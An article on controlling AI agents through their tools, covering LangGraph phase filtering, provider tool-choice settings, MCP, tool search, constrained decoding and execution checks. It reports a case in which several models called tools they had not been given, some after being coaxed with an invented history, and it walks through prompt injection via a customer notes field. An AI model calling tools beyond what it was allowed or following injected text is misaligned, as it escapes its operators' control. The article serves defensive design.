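# Restricting what AI agents can do by controlling their tools: LangGraph, tool-use APIs and the Model Context Protocol

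## How an agent's tool call is requested and carried out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and chooses most of those steps as it goes. LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, distinguishes agents from workflows, which follow code paths that a programmer set in advance. An agent decides its own process and which tools to use. A tool is a function that surrounding software runs when the model requests it. The software gives the model each tool's name, a short description and a schema of its parameters. Typical tools read a database, send an email or edit a file. Without tools a model can only write text, so most of what an agent can do can be controlled through its tools.

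The host is the program that runs the agent. It calls the model, decides what the model sees and passes on the model's tool calls. The executor is the part of the host that receives a tool call and runs the matching code.

For example, an agent that keeps customer records for a small firm might have three tools: `get_record` returns a customer's record, `update_record` changes a field in a record, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. The firm wants the agent to work in two phases, or stages of the task. The host records the current phase in its own state, and each phase has its own set of permitted tools. In the first phase, the agent should only read, so that it works out what needs changing before it can change anything. In the second, it may write, which includes sending email because a sent email can't be taken back.

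### One turn of the loop

A staff member types a message saying that a customer, Ms Okafor, has moved, and gives her new address. The host selects which tool descriptions to include and sends them to the model as text with this message. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, as of September 2026, OpenAI inserts the descriptions into the system message (the instructions at the start of the model's input) in a syntax the model was trained on, and bills them as input.

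The model's reply can be an ordinary answer or a tool call. A tool call is a small piece of structured data, along these lines:

```json
{"name": "get_record", "arguments": {"record_id": "4127"}}
```

At this point nothing has accessed record 4127. *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The executor finds the function that matches the name in the call and runs it with the arguments. The host then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the function's result. The model may answer with another call, perhaps to `update_record`, and the host repeats the process. In Anthropic's interface, each reply includes a field giving the reason the model stopped. The host continues the loop while that reason is a tool call and ends it for any other reason, such as a finished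 answer, a length limit or a refusal.

All control over the agent comes from the step between the model's reply and the execution of the tool call, where the host's programmer can put any code. That code can refuse the call after a test (an execution check), hold it until a person decides, or run it unchecked, as many simple hosts do. OpenAI's guide includes a sample executor with one branch for a weather function, one for `send_email`, and an error for every other name. This limits the model to functions that have a branch. But the `send_email` branch passes the recipient and body straight to the mail function, and the sample never checks whether the message should go to that person.

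The model does not have to supply every argument. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the program already knows. If the user picked an order from a menu, for example, the model should call the refund function without an order number, and the code should supply it. OpenAI gives this advice to improve accuracy, but it also restricts what the model can do. If the host fixes the record number to the customer whose case is open, the model can still get Ms Okafor's address wrong but cannot write to anyone else's record.

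Tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, including web search, web fetching and code execution, are one large exception to the host's control over each call. A single request from the host can trigger several searches, which usually finish before the host sees the response. The host's code therefore cannot refuse an individual call to these tools. Its main decision is whether to enable each tool beforehand.

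### Where LangGraph, the provider's API and MCP sit

An agent often uses all three at once because they cover different parts of the loop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over the protocol, and an MCP client is the component of the host application that connects to the server.

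| Step | Provider's API | LangGraph | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the tools | The host lists them in its request to the model | The programmer binds them to the model object | The client fetches them from the server with `tools/list` |
| Requesting a call | The model's reply holds a name and arguments | The model node adds that reply to the shared state | Outside the protocol |
| Running the code | The host does this, or the provider for some tools | The tool node does this | The server does this when it receives `tools/call` |
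| Returning the result | The host puts it in the next request | The tool node adds it to the shared state | The server replies to the client, which passes it on |

LangGraph organises the host as a graph. LangChain's *Graph API* describes three kinds of part: a shared state, nodes (functions that read the state and return updates to it) and edges (which determine the node that runs next). The calculator agent in LangChain's *Quickstart* is a nearly minimal example. Its state holds the list of messages and a count of model calls. One node calls the model. A second node looks up each tool call in the latest message by name in a dictionary, runs the function it finds and appends the result to the messages. A conditional edge between the two nodes is a function that sends the run to the tool node if the model's last message contains a tool call and otherwise ends the run.

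The program uses the same list of tools to describe them to the model and to build the dictionary, but these are separate steps. Exposure means including a tool's description in a request to the model, and registration means making its code available to the executor under its name. A host can do either without the other. The conditional edge does not restrict which tool runs, because it checks only whether there is a tool call. If the program had the record-keeping agent's tools instead of addition and division, it would run `update_record` whenever the model called it, in the first phase as well as the second.

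LangGraph also includes a ready-made executor, described in LangChain's *ToolNode*. It runs the tool calls in the model's last message, in parallel if there are several, and returns the results as messages. A tool run this way can also read values from the graph's state that the model never generated, which is one way to supply the fixed record number. Since version 1.1.4, LangGraph has by default stopped a run after 10,007 steps. Each turn of the calculator's loop takes two steps, one for each node, so a runaway agent could go through about 5,000 rounds of tool calls before LangGraph stopped it.

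With MCP, the tool's code runs in a server instead of the host. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision, the host creates a separate client for each server, enforces security policy and handles the user's authorization decisions. The full conversation stays with the host. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. If the firm's records sit behind an MCP server, the model's request for `get_record` reaches the host as before, but the client then forwards the name and arguments to the server, whose code opens the record. The call can therefore be checked in both the host and the server, which may belong to different organisations. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs and apply their own access controls.

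The same revision made MCP stateless. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, so each request is now self-contained. A server can still pause during a call to request information from the user through the client (elicitation), much as LangGraph can pause a run with its interrupt function. But the protocol doesn't track a task's progress, so developers who want the record-keeping agent to work in phases have to build them into the host or the permissions that go with each request.

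The previous revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) listed principles on consent and on caution with tools. It said that the protocol could not enforce them and left that job to the people who build hosts and servers. A host that ignores all of these principles can still exchange valid messages with a server.

### Four sources of misuse

Suppose the executor receives a call to `update_record` that would change the bank details on record 4127. Such a call can arise in several ways, which require different defences.

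A user may request a tool call for bad reasons. An employee with an account on the system can type a dishonest instruction, and a model that does as it is told will pass it on. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial paper whose vocabulary security engineers still use, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared computer system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

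The instruction may also have come from somebody who has no account at all. Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. When `get_record` fetches Ms Okafor's record, the loop adds the contents to the same stream of messages as the employee's request, and both reach the model as text. If the firm lets customers fill in a notes field, any customer can write text that the model will read. The model can mistake that text for an instruction even when the employee is honest and none of the software is malicious.

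A dishonest tool server has more ways to cause harm, because it writes the descriptions that the host shows the model, receives the model's arguments, runs the code and writes the result. It could describe a tool as only looking up a record when the tool also copies that record elsewhere. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat a server's annotations, the optional notes on how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted. It also recommends showing users the inputs before the call is sent, to prevent accidental or deliberate leaks of private data.

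The model also sometimes gets an argument wrong, for example by picking the neighbouring record or misreading a date. By default, LangGraph's tool node reports invalid arguments to the model in an error message, and MCP has a result type for the same purpose, so the model can correct itself and try again. This doesn't catch a wrong value that fits the schema, such as the number of another real customer.

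A dishonest employee, an injected note and an honest mistake can all produce exactly the same call, so the executor can't tell them apart by inspecting the tool name and arguments. A useful test has to use other information, such as the current phase, the user's identity or the customer whose case is open. A dishonest server is a different problem, because the call may be proper and the harm lies in the server code that responds to it.

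A control also has to be stronger to stop deliberate misuse than to prevent accidents. Saltzer and Schroeder did not count a feature as security if it only prevents mistakes, since a determined user can get round it. A line in the system message telling the model not to write during the first phase is such a feature. It will probably reduce slips, but if injected text tells the model to write, the model has two conflicting instructions and may follow either.

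### Least privilege and a check on every access

Giving the agent `get_record` first and the other tools later applies least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. The principle fits an airline example that Saltzer and Schroeder give near the start of their paper to show that the users of one system should not all have the same authority. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for people whose names he can supply, but only the boarding agent may print the passenger list. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation desk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Even if nobody suspects the reservation agent of anything, he does not need the list, and without it he can give away less through malice, trickery or accident. Least privilege suits AI agents for the same reason,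 because it limits the damage without anyone having to know which of the four sources is causing it.

A related principle in the paper is that access decisions should be based on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access. For the record-keeping agent, this means listing the tools allowed in each phase. If a programmer later adds a `delete_record` tool and forgets to update the first phase's list, the agent can't use the tool in that phase, whereas it could if the list only named forbidden tools.

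Permissions are only as effective as the mechanism that enforces them. Complete mediation is the requirement that every access to every object be checked for authority. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a later commentary, calls it the core of access control today. The component that does the checking is a reference monitor, an idea for which engineers usually cite *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The monitor must run on every access, and the party it restricts must not be able to alter it. It should also be small enough for people to inspect, because a flaw in a check goes unnoticed during normal use, when nobody is trying to get past it.

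An agent's executor fits that description only partly. Every call to a tool that the host runs goes through it, but provider-run tools such as web search bypass it, as does whatever an MCP server does after accepting a call. The model only produces text, so it cannot change the executor directly, but it may be able to do so through a tool. Anthropic, for example, publishes ready-made descriptions for tools that run shell commands and edit files. An agent with one of these tools and write access to the host's own code or settings could rewrite the check meant to restrain it.

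Phases raise a subtler version of the same problem. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that finding out whether a user can read a file means checking whether he has permission now, whether he can change the permissions, and whether he can change who may change them. In LangGraph, as LangChain notes, any node can write to any part of the shared state, and a tool can return an object that updates the state and picks the next node. A programmer might well give the record-keeping agent a fourth tool that marks the reading as finished and moves the task into its second phase. If that tool changes the phase without checking anything first, the model can call it at any time and then write with its next call.

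## Showing the model different tools at different phases

A host can limit the model's options before it chooses a tool by showing it only the tools for the current phase. The record-keeping agent's first request would describe only `get_record`, and the host would send the other two descriptions once the task reached its second phase. How much this restricts the agent depends on which tools the executor can run before then, and on what moves the task from one phase to the next.

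### Exposure and registration

For each request to the model, let E be the set of tools the host exposes and R the set it has registered with the executor. E can change with every request, while R often stays fixed after the program builds the agent.

A tool in both E and R works normally. If a tool is in E but not in R, the model can request it correctly, but the call fails because the executor has no code under that name. This is a nuisance but does no harm. A tool in R but not in E is riskier. The model will seldom call a tool it has no description of, but the code is still there, and only the executor can stop a call that names it.

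A(p) is the set of tools permitted in phase p. Hiding all other tools from the model makes E equal to A(p). A stricter design also makes R equal to A(p), so the executor cannot run any other tools.

Programmers can easily change one set and think they have changed both. *Are dynamic tool lists allowed when using create_agent?*, an undated forum answer by a user who had read through LangChain's source code, explains that LangGraph registers tools when the program creates a `ToolNode`. The node copies the tools into its own table of names, so later edits to the original list don't affect it. If a programmer deletes `update_record` from that list halfway through a task, the executor still has it.

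### From phase to tool list

The algorithm is short. In outline, for the record-keeping agent:

```python
PERMITTED = {
    "read":  {"get_record"},
    "write": {"get_record", "update_record", "send_email"},
}

while True:
    allowed = PERMITTED[state["phase"]]            # A(p)
    visible = [t for t in TOOLS if t.name in allowed]
    reply = call_model(state["messages"], tools=visible)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
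        break
    results = run_tools(reply.tool_calls)
    state["messages"] += [reply, *results]
    state["phase"] = next_phase(state)             # a rule in code
```

On each iteration, the host reads the phase from its own state, looks up A(p) and sends the model only those tools' descriptions. If a bug sets the phase to a value that isn't in the table, the lookup fails and the run stops, which is better than falling back to the full list.

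Most of the security depends on `next_phase`. For Ms Okafor's change of address, the function could return "write" once the host has fetched the record for the open case and the staff member has clicked a button, which the model can't click, to start making changes. A rule that searched the model's replies for a sentence like "I have finished reading" would look similar in the code but restrict almost nothing, since the model could start the write phase by writing that sentence.

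The remaining tools' descriptions also need checking, because they may mention the hidden tools. Nous Research's agent program, Hermes Agent, does this automatically. According to *Tools runtime*, it filters the tools and then rewrites some of the remaining schemas to refer only to tools that passed the filter, so that the model doesn't hallucinate tools it doesn't have. Old messages are harder to clean up. If the record-keeping agent finishes with one customer and goes back to reading for the next, the conversation still contains its earlier calls to `update_record`, including the tool's name and arguments.

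### Phases in LangGraph and LangChain

In LangGraph, the most direct way to build phases is to give each one its own nodes. One model node binds only `get_record`, and a second binds all three tools. A conditional edge reads the phase from the shared state and picks the model node that runs next. If the programmer also builds a separate tool node from each list, registration changes with the phase too, because each `ToolNode` has its own table and the reading phase's table has no entry for `update_record`. If the two model nodes share one tool node, the phase changes only which tools the model sees.

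The other approach keeps one model node and changes its list of tools. LangChain's *How to handle large numbers of tools*, an older LangGraph guide that was online in September 2025, builds a toy agent with one tool for each company in the S&P 500. A first node searches the tool descriptions for those closest to the user's message and stores the matches in the shared state. The model node then binds only the stored tools, while the tool node always holds every tool. In the sample run, the user asks about AMD in 2022, the search selects four tools, and the model calls the right one. A programmer could turn this into a phase system by replacing the search with a lookup of A(p).

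The same guide shows what can go wrong when the host hides a tool that the model needs. The programmer deliberately removes the AMD tool from the first selection. In the printed run, the model calls the tool for Accenture, a different company, instead of reporting that it lacks a suitable tool. It reaches the AMD tool only after a second selection. One contrived run is little evidence of how often this happens, and a stray lookup of Accenture's revenue is harmless. But a model that uses the nearest available tool could do damage if that tool writes data, so each phase should include every tool that its part of the task requires.

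LangChain also offers a ready-made agent loop, `create_agent`, which runs on LangGraph. Programmers adjust it with middleware, meaning functions that run at fixed points in the loop. LangChain's *Custom middleware*, as of May 2026, describes a hook called `wrap_model_call` that receives each request before it goes to the model and can replace its list of tools. Middleware can also add fields of its own to the agent's state, and one of these can hold the phase:

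```python
@wrap_model_call(state_schema=CaseState)
def tools_for_phase(request, handler):
    allowed = PERMITTED[request.state.get("phase", "read")]
    visible = [t for t in request.tools if t.name in allowed]
    return handler(request.override(tools=visible))
```

The filter can depend on more than the phase. LangChain's *Context engineering* lists three sources of information for choosing tools: the state of the current run, a long-term store, and fixed settings that the program passes in when the run starts. The firm could use these fixed settings to keep `send_email` from trainees in every phase.

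This pattern only filters tools, all of which the program must register upfront, according to LangChain's sample code. So R contains everything from the start and only E varies. A program can also add a tool that didn't exist when it built the agent, such as one it has just discovered on an MCP server. `wrap_model_call` can show this tool to the model, but the tool node has no code for it. As the answer to *Are dynamic tool lists allowed when using create_agent?* explains, the programmer also has to write a `wrap_tool_call` hook, which intercepts the call and supplies the function to run.

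The order of the middleware also matters. LangChain nests these hooks so that the first in the list wraps all the others, and it advises programmers to put critical middleware first. That advice seems wrong for a tool filter, because the first hook passes its shortened list of tools inward, and any later hook can replace that list before the request reaches the model. A phase filter is sure to control which tools the model sees only if it comes last.

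### A list that changes during a run

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents, lets a tool change the list while the agent is running. Microsoft's *Controlling tool availability* calls this progressive tool exposure. As of June 2026 the feature was experimental and available only in Python, and it did not cover agents that act by writing code for a sandbox. Its main example happens to be a record-keeping agent. In shortened form:

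```python
@tool
def get_record(record_id, ctx):
    """(the description that the model reads)"""
    ctx.add_tools(update_record)
    return load(record_id)

agent = Agent(client=client, tools=[get_record])
```

The run for Ms Okafor starts with one tool, `get_record`, which the model calls with record number 4127. The framework passes the function a second argument, `ctx`, which is never sent to the model and gives access to the live tool list. The function adds `update_record` to that list and returns the record. The framework then sends both tool descriptions in its next call to the model, which can now request the change of address.

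Microsoft notes that a change to the tool list takes effect the next time the framework calls the model, and that any calls the model has already requested in the same batch still run. This hardly matters when a function adds a tool, but it matters more when one removes a tool with `remove_tools`. Suppose the firm wants one change per task, and has `update_record` remove itself after it runs. If the model requests three updates in one reply, all three go through. A programmer can prevent this through the model provider's settings. For example, setting OpenAI's `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits each reply to at most one call.

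The list also resets to its original contents at the start of every run, which normally means with every new user message. If the agent fetches the record and then asks the staff member which of two addresses is current, it has to fetch the record again after getting the answer before it can write. Microsoft presents this as a benefit because the restriction returns without extra code. But the reset also undoes removals. If a host removed `send_email` after finding something suspicious in a record, the tool would be available again with the next message unless the host kept its own record of the decision.

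`remove_tools` ignores names that aren't in the list, so misspelling a tool's name raises no error and leaves that tool in the list. Starting with a short list and adding tools is safer, because a mistake then leaves the agent with too few tools, which somebody will notice.

The example guarantees an order of events. In an ordinary run, the model gets `update_record` only after a read. Microsoft describes `get_record` as unlocking `update_record` "for the same record", but this version doesn't compare the two record numbers, so the model could fetch record 4127 and then update 4128. Microsoft makes that comparison in a separate example, with a check that runs before the tool does. The description also reveals the hidden tool's name in the first request, which Nous Research's rewriting is meant to avoid.

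Calling `get_record` both adds a customer's notes to the conversation and unlocks `update_record`, so the model gains the tool to carry out an injected instruction just as it receives that instruction. The gate therefore doesn't protect against prompt injection in the notes, though it does keep the model from being offered `update_record` before it has read any record in that run.

### Choosing among tools through the provider's API

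The frameworks above change the list of tools in the request. Providers also let the host keep the list unchanged and restrict or direct the model's choice through a separate setting, which OpenAI and Anthropic both call `tool_choice`.

By default, the model decides whether to call a tool. As of September 2026, OpenAI also offered settings that require at least one call, force a particular function, or allow no calls. Anthropic listed the same four options in June 2025 under slightly different names. Forcing a call only steers the model. If the record-keeping agent's host forced it to call `get_record` first, the model would still choose the record number and could call any tool in the list on its next turn. When a first call is forced, Microsoft's framework automatically stops forcing it after one iteration.

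Lists of allowed functions come closer to a real restriction. With OpenAI's `allowed_tools`, the host sends all three descriptions every time and names the subset that the model may call. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, as of June 2026, describes an equivalent list, `allowed_function_names`, which is used together with a mode. In ANY mode, the model can choose only from the list but must call a function every time, so it can never finish with an ordinary answer. VALIDATED mode also limits the model to the list but allows plain text, so it suits an agent better. Google doesn't describe what the list does in AUTO, the usual default mode, so a host shouldn't rely on it there.

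With any of these settings, the host relies on the provider to restrict the model to the subset. The descriptions of the disallowed tools are still in the model's context, so it may mention those tools to the user or make plans that involve them. The executor on the firm's side doesn't receive the setting unless the programmer passes it on.

### Why caching favours a fixed list

Leaving the forbidden tools out would be simpler, but developers hesitate mainly because of the price. The host sends the whole conversation again on every turn of the loop. With prompt caching, providers keep the processed form of a request for a while and reuse it at a discount if the next request begins with exactly the same text. As of October 2025, reading text from the cache cost a tenth of the normal input price, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

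The discount applies only to the text before the first change, and Anthropic puts tool definitions first, followed by the system message and then the conversation. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, as of November 2026, states that changing any tool definition invalidates the entire cache, while changing `tool_choice` invalidates only the conversation part. Suppose a request is 40,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure text). Read from the cache, it costs as much as 4,000 tokens at the normal price. If the host adds `update_record` to the front of the tool list, it pays for all 40,000 on the next request.

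OpenAI says the purpose of `allowed_tools` is to make the same saving by letting a developer change which tools the model may use without changing the tool list. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode in which the model analyses a project before editing anything, much like the record-keeping agent's first phase. Anthropic says that entering this mode appends instructions to the conversation, so the cached system prompt stays valid. On their own, however, these instructions don't prevent the model from making edits.

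For many agents, the saving from caching doesn't justify giving up a shorter tool list. The host pays full price for one request after each phase change, then builds up a new cache. The record-keeping agent changes phase once per customer, so perhaps one request in a dozen is charged at full price. Losing that saving becomes a serious objection when the host recomputes the tool list on every turn, as it might if it searches for relevant tools each time.

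### Tool search and deferred loading

Developers also hide tools for reasons unrelated to security. Tool descriptions use tokens that the host pays for, and models choose less reliably from long lists. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, as of November 2026, puts the descriptions for a typical set-up with five servers, including GitHub and Slack, at about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work. It also says that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool beyond 30 to 50 tools. OpenAI recommends fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, but only as a soft suggestion. Both companies give their figures without the tests behind them, and the spread suggests that there is no sharp threshold. An agent with three tools is well below all these figures, so the firm's only good reason to hide `update_record` is control.

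Providers offer tool search to handle long lists of tools. The host marks most of its tools for deferred loading, and the model searches for the ones it needs. In Anthropic's version, the host still sends every full definition in every request, but the API keeps the deferred ones out of the model's input until a search finds them. It then inserts them at that point in the conversation, so the cached beginning stays the same. Anthropic says this typically cuts the tokens used for tool descriptions by over 85 per cent.

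OpenAI's *Tool search*, as of November 2026, explains that the model still sees the name and description of each individually deferred function, and that only the parameter schema is withheld until the search. To hide the functions themselves, the developer has to group them in a namespace, a named collection such as `crm` for customer records. The model then sees only the group's name and description.

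| Control | What the model sees of the tool | Effect on calls |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool out of the list | Nothing | The model has no description to work from |
| Allowed-function list | The full description | The provider limits calls to the subset |
| Forced or required call | The full description | Steers the next call only |
| Deferred function, OpenAI | Name and description | Available after a search |
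| Deferred function in a namespace, OpenAI | The group's name and description | Available after a search |
| Deferred tool, Anthropic | Nothing until a search finds it | Available after a search |

### Phases that the model can change

In all deferred cases, the model decides when to search and what to search for. Anthropic's search returns up to five tools by default, but the model can raise this limit to 10,000, the maximum number of deferred tools in a request. If an injected note tells the model to send an email, the model can search for an email tool and use it. The search adds a step and a line in the log but doesn't block access to deferred tools.

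Loader tools work the same way. In another of Microsoft's examples, the agent starts with a single tool, `load_math_tools`, which adds functions for factorials and Fibonacci numbers whenever the model calls it. LangChain's *Progressive Tool Disclosure with Deep Agents* (April 2026) gives the model a small core set of tools and a `search_tools` function. Middleware checks the conversation for earlier searches and exposes every tool whose name or description contains the search term. An empty search term matches every tool, and a tool stays visible for as long as the search that found it remains in the history. The executor can run all 45 tools in the example from the start. This is acceptable for a feature meant to save context, but it does not provide access control. LangChain notes that if tools can be sorted in advance by user role or conversation phase, the developer can drop the search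 function and filter on the state instead.

The two kinds of phase change differ in whether the change depends on a fact that the model cannot bring about by itself, not simply in whether the model makes a call. LangChain's *Dynamic tool calling in LangGraph agents*, an undated announcement, suggests requiring an authentication tool before exposing sensitive actions. The model may well start that process, but the tool succeeds only if the user supplies valid credentials. With `load_math_tools`, the model only has to call the tool. Microsoft's `get_record` is nearly as weak, since the model can always find some record to read.

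A developer can use tool search to save context and still enforce the phases in code. OpenAI offers a version of tool search that runs in the host. The model sends a query and receives only the tools that the host's program returns. If that program searches within A(p) instead of the whole catalogue, a search for `update_record` in the first phase returns nothing. The allowed-function list also applies to tools loaded by a search, so the host can use it to restrict the tools a second time.

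The host can also add tools without a search. OpenAI accepts an `additional_tools` item mid-conversation, which makes new tools available from that point on. When the staff member clicks the button to start making changes, the host can append the two writing tools there, and everything before them stays in the cache. This suits phases that only add tools. Removing a loaded tool means editing an earlier part of the conversation, which invalidates the cache from that point on. For the next customer, the firm would do better to start a new conversation with only `get_record`, which also clears out whatever was in Ms Okafor's notes.

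## Refusing a tool call before it runs

A model can still call a tool that the host has hidden if it finds the tool's name in a user's message, an old tool call or a document, or guesses it. For example, a model that has just used `get_record` could easily guess `update_record`.

### Calls to unlisted tools

Czapla (2026) came across an unauthorized tool call by accident, as he describes in *The unauthorized tool call problem*, an article for the AI research company Answer.AI. He was working in Solveit, a programming environment where any Python function can serve as a tool once the user grants access to it. Claude 4.5 called a function named `add_msg`, which he had not yet granted it access to, and made up the parameters. The call ran, and a new note appeared in his document.

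He then reproduced the problem in a small program built on Claudette, Answer.AI's library for Anthropic's API. The program described only one tool to Claude Opus 4.6, `read_url`, which fetches a web page. It also contained a dummy function, `read_secret`, that only prints a warning. Czapla set the library to look up function names among everything the program had defined. His first message implied that `read_secret` was available, and the model included it in a list of its tools. When he asked for the function in his second message, the model requested it and the library ran it.

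Here E contained only `read_url`, while R was in effect the whole program. A programmer can easily end up with this arrangement. If Claudette receives only a list of tools, it builds its lookup table from that list, and a call to anything else finds no code to run. The risk arises when the functions are somewhere else, such as in a notebook session or behind an MCP connection, because it is then convenient to give the model a short list of descriptions and the executor the whole connection.

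In Czapla's MCP example, the host gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of only one of the many tools on GitHub's server, `list_issues`. The model still called `get_me`, which returns the account holder's profile, and told Czapla his email address. The request carried Czapla's own access token, so there was little reason for the server to refuse it. Only the host had the information that the model was supposed to have just one tool.

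Czapla switched off Claudette's own check for both demonstrations, since Answer.AI had already fixed its libraries with a few lines of code. The results also depended on small details of wording. Adding an exclamation mark to the first message made the model decline, and then changing the name of a code module in the same message made it call the tool again. Czapla says that models refuse a plain request for an unlisted tool virtually every time. He didn't measure rates, though he noted in a code comment that Claude Haiku 4.5 made the call about half the time. An ordinary agent might make such a call very rarely, but a programmer can't rule it out by seeing the model decline a few prompts.

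Gemini 3 Flash declined the version that had worked on Claude, so Czapla supplied an invented conversation history in which the model had already used `add_msg` successfully. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro both requested the function after he told them to try again, and Grok 4.1 Fast requested it straight away. None of these calls ran, because he tested these models through another Answer.AI library and left its check on.

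The invented history is relevant to phases because the record-keeping agent has a similar history when it returns to reading, except that its calls to `update_record` are real.

The library's check also helped the conversation, because it refused the call without ending the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested `read_secret`, received an error saying that the tool was not defined, and told the user that it didn't have the function after all.

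### What LangGraph's ToolNode does

LangGraph's ready-made executor, `ToolNode`, leaves the same gap when a program registers more tools than it shows the model. LangChain lists three kinds of input for the node: the graph's state, a list of messages, or a bare list of tool calls. The last two inputs and the node's constructor don't specify which tool descriptions the model received. The state could include that information, but by default the node reads only messages from it. The node matches each call against `tools_by_name`, its table of registered tools.

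An answer in the LangChain forum thread *How to dynamically bind a tool to the ToolNode* describes the node as a dispatcher that runs any registered tool the model calls. It recommends registering every tool in one node and showing the model only a shortlist. This is sensible for an agent with hundreds of harmless tools, but it means the record-keeping agent's `ToolNode` will run `update_record` in the first phase if the model calls it, even though middleware has hidden the tool's description.

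Calls to unknown tool names are less dangerous because there is no code to run. According to another answer in that thread, the Python version of `ToolNode` returns an error message so the model can correct itself. In *ToolNode throws unhandled error for invalid tool names*, john-rtr reported that, as of January 2026, an unknown name crashed the whole run in the JavaScript version in the `langchain` package, because the node looked up the name before its error handling began. limerickgds described the same crash in *Allow graceful handling of "Tool not found" errors in LangGraph ToolNode* and found that custom middleware could not intercept the call. Other users were still asking for a solution in that thread as of September 2026.

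For security, a crash is better than running the wrong code. But anyone who can get the model to call a nonexistent tool can stop the agent. Middleware that counts suspicious calls would also miss these.

For registered tools, the programmer can put a phase check in the `wrap_tool_call` hook. LangChain's *ToolCallRequest* lists what the hook receives: the call, the matching tool if there is one, the graph's state and details of the current run. The hook also gets a function that runs the tool, and the tool runs only if the hook calls that function:

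```python
def check_phase(request, execute):
    name = request.tool_call["name"]
    if name not in PERMITTED[request.state["phase"]]:
        return ToolMessage(
            content=f"{name} is not available in this phase.",
            tool_call_id=request.tool_call["id"],
            status="error",
        )
    return execute(request)

tool_node = ToolNode(TOOLS, wrap_tool_call=check_phase)
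```

If the model calls `update_record` during the first phase, this code returns an error without reaching `execute`, regardless of what the model saw. A separate tool node for each phase would also block the call, but a check in the hook can test the call's arguments as well as the tool's name.

LangChain allows a wrapper to call `execute` several times, for example to retry after a failure, and to change the request each time. A wrapper that retries `send_email` after a timeout may send the same email twice. As with the tool filter, the check should be the innermost wrapper. Otherwise, another wrapper could change the record number after the check has approved it.

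### Preventing the call with constrained decoding

A provider can also prevent the model from writing the name of an unlisted tool. A language model produces its reply one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, the provider's software turns the tool schemas into a grammar and, before picking each token, rules out every token that the grammar doesn't allow at that point. If `get_record` is the only tool in the request, the name in a tool call can only be `get_record`, even if the model gives `update_record` a higher probability. The same method controls the form of the arguments, so a field that requires an integer can't contain a word.

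Czapla says that OpenAI solved the problem by using constrained decoding by default, but that users can still coax its models into forbidden calls. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Strict tool use* offers constrained decoding as a setting on each tool. When `strict` is true, Anthropic guarantees that the arguments match the schema and that the tool's name is that of a tool in the request or one that runs on Anthropic's servers.

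Constrained decoding changes what the model can write, which can push it towards another tool. When Czapla gave GPT-5.2 the invented history with `add_msg`, the model could only call `read_url`. In one run it called `read_url` with an empty address, and in another it fetched the same example page nine times, until it had used up its tool calls. This was harmless because `read_url` only reads web pages. If the nearest substitute had been a tool that modifies data, the model could have changed the wrong data. The toy agent made a similar substitution when it had no tool for AMD and looked up Accenture instead.

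The grammar also takes time to build. When Czapla tried Anthropic's version in February 2026, it was still in beta. The first request with a single strict tool took an extra half minute. He then tried 100 tools, and the API rejected them, first for having too many optional parameters and then for exceeding the limit of 20 strict tools. It also rejected 20 tools because the compiled grammar was too large. With 15 tools the request went through, but compilation took about a minute and the model took twice as long to reply.

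The feature has since left beta, but as of December 2026 Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the same limits of 20 strict tools and 24 optional parameters in total, and a maximum compilation time of 180 seconds. Each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar, which explains why a few long schemas can be harder to compile than many short ones. Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but a change to the set of tools can require a new one. The record-keeping agent alternates between two fixed lists, so it should rarely have to wait if Anthropic stores a grammar for each, while an agent that assembles a new list on every turn could have to wait each time.

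Anthropic advises developers who reach the limits to mark only their critical tools as strict. It doesn't say whether the guarantee on names still covers the whole request when some tools are not strict, so a host that mixes strict and non-strict tools should check the names itself.

Schemas can also restrict some values. In Ms Okafor's case, the host could declare that `record_id` must be "4127", and the grammar would rule out every other number. But the schema would then change with each customer, so the agent would need a new grammar each time and lose its prompt cache. Anthropic stores compiled schemas separately from the conversation, with weaker privacy protection, and tells customers who handle health data not to put patient information in them. A simpler design leaves the record number out of the schema and has the host supply it.

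Other rules don't fit in the grammar at all. Anthropic's version doesn't support minimum and maximum values, so it can't limit a refund to £100. Most of its helper libraries remove such a limit from the schema and add it to the field's description, where the model can ignore it. Some then use ordinary code to check the model's reply against the original limit. Even when the schema has a fixed list of text values, the model can return one with different capital letters, so an exact comparison may refuse a valid call.

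### The execution check

The host can test the same things, and many more, after the model requests a call. In outline:

```python
def reason_to_refuse(call, state, pending):
    if call.name not in PERMITTED[state["phase"]]:
        return "tool not permitted in this phase"
    if not fits_schema(call.arguments, SCHEMAS[call.name]):
        return "arguments do not fit the schema"
    if not POLICY[call.name](call.arguments, state):
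        return "values not permitted"
    if call not in pending:
        return "no model reply requested this call"
    return None
```

The executor runs the tool only if the function returns `None`. The first test is the phase check described earlier. The second compares the arguments with the tool's schema, and the third applies the firm's rules to their values. The last uses `pending` to check whether the model requested this call.

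The host should run these tests immediately before the tool runs, using the current state. Suppose the model requests an update during the second phase, and the staff member closes the case while the call waits in a queue. The host should now refuse the call because the phase has changed, even though the call was acceptable when the model made it.

### Arguments that the schema leaves out

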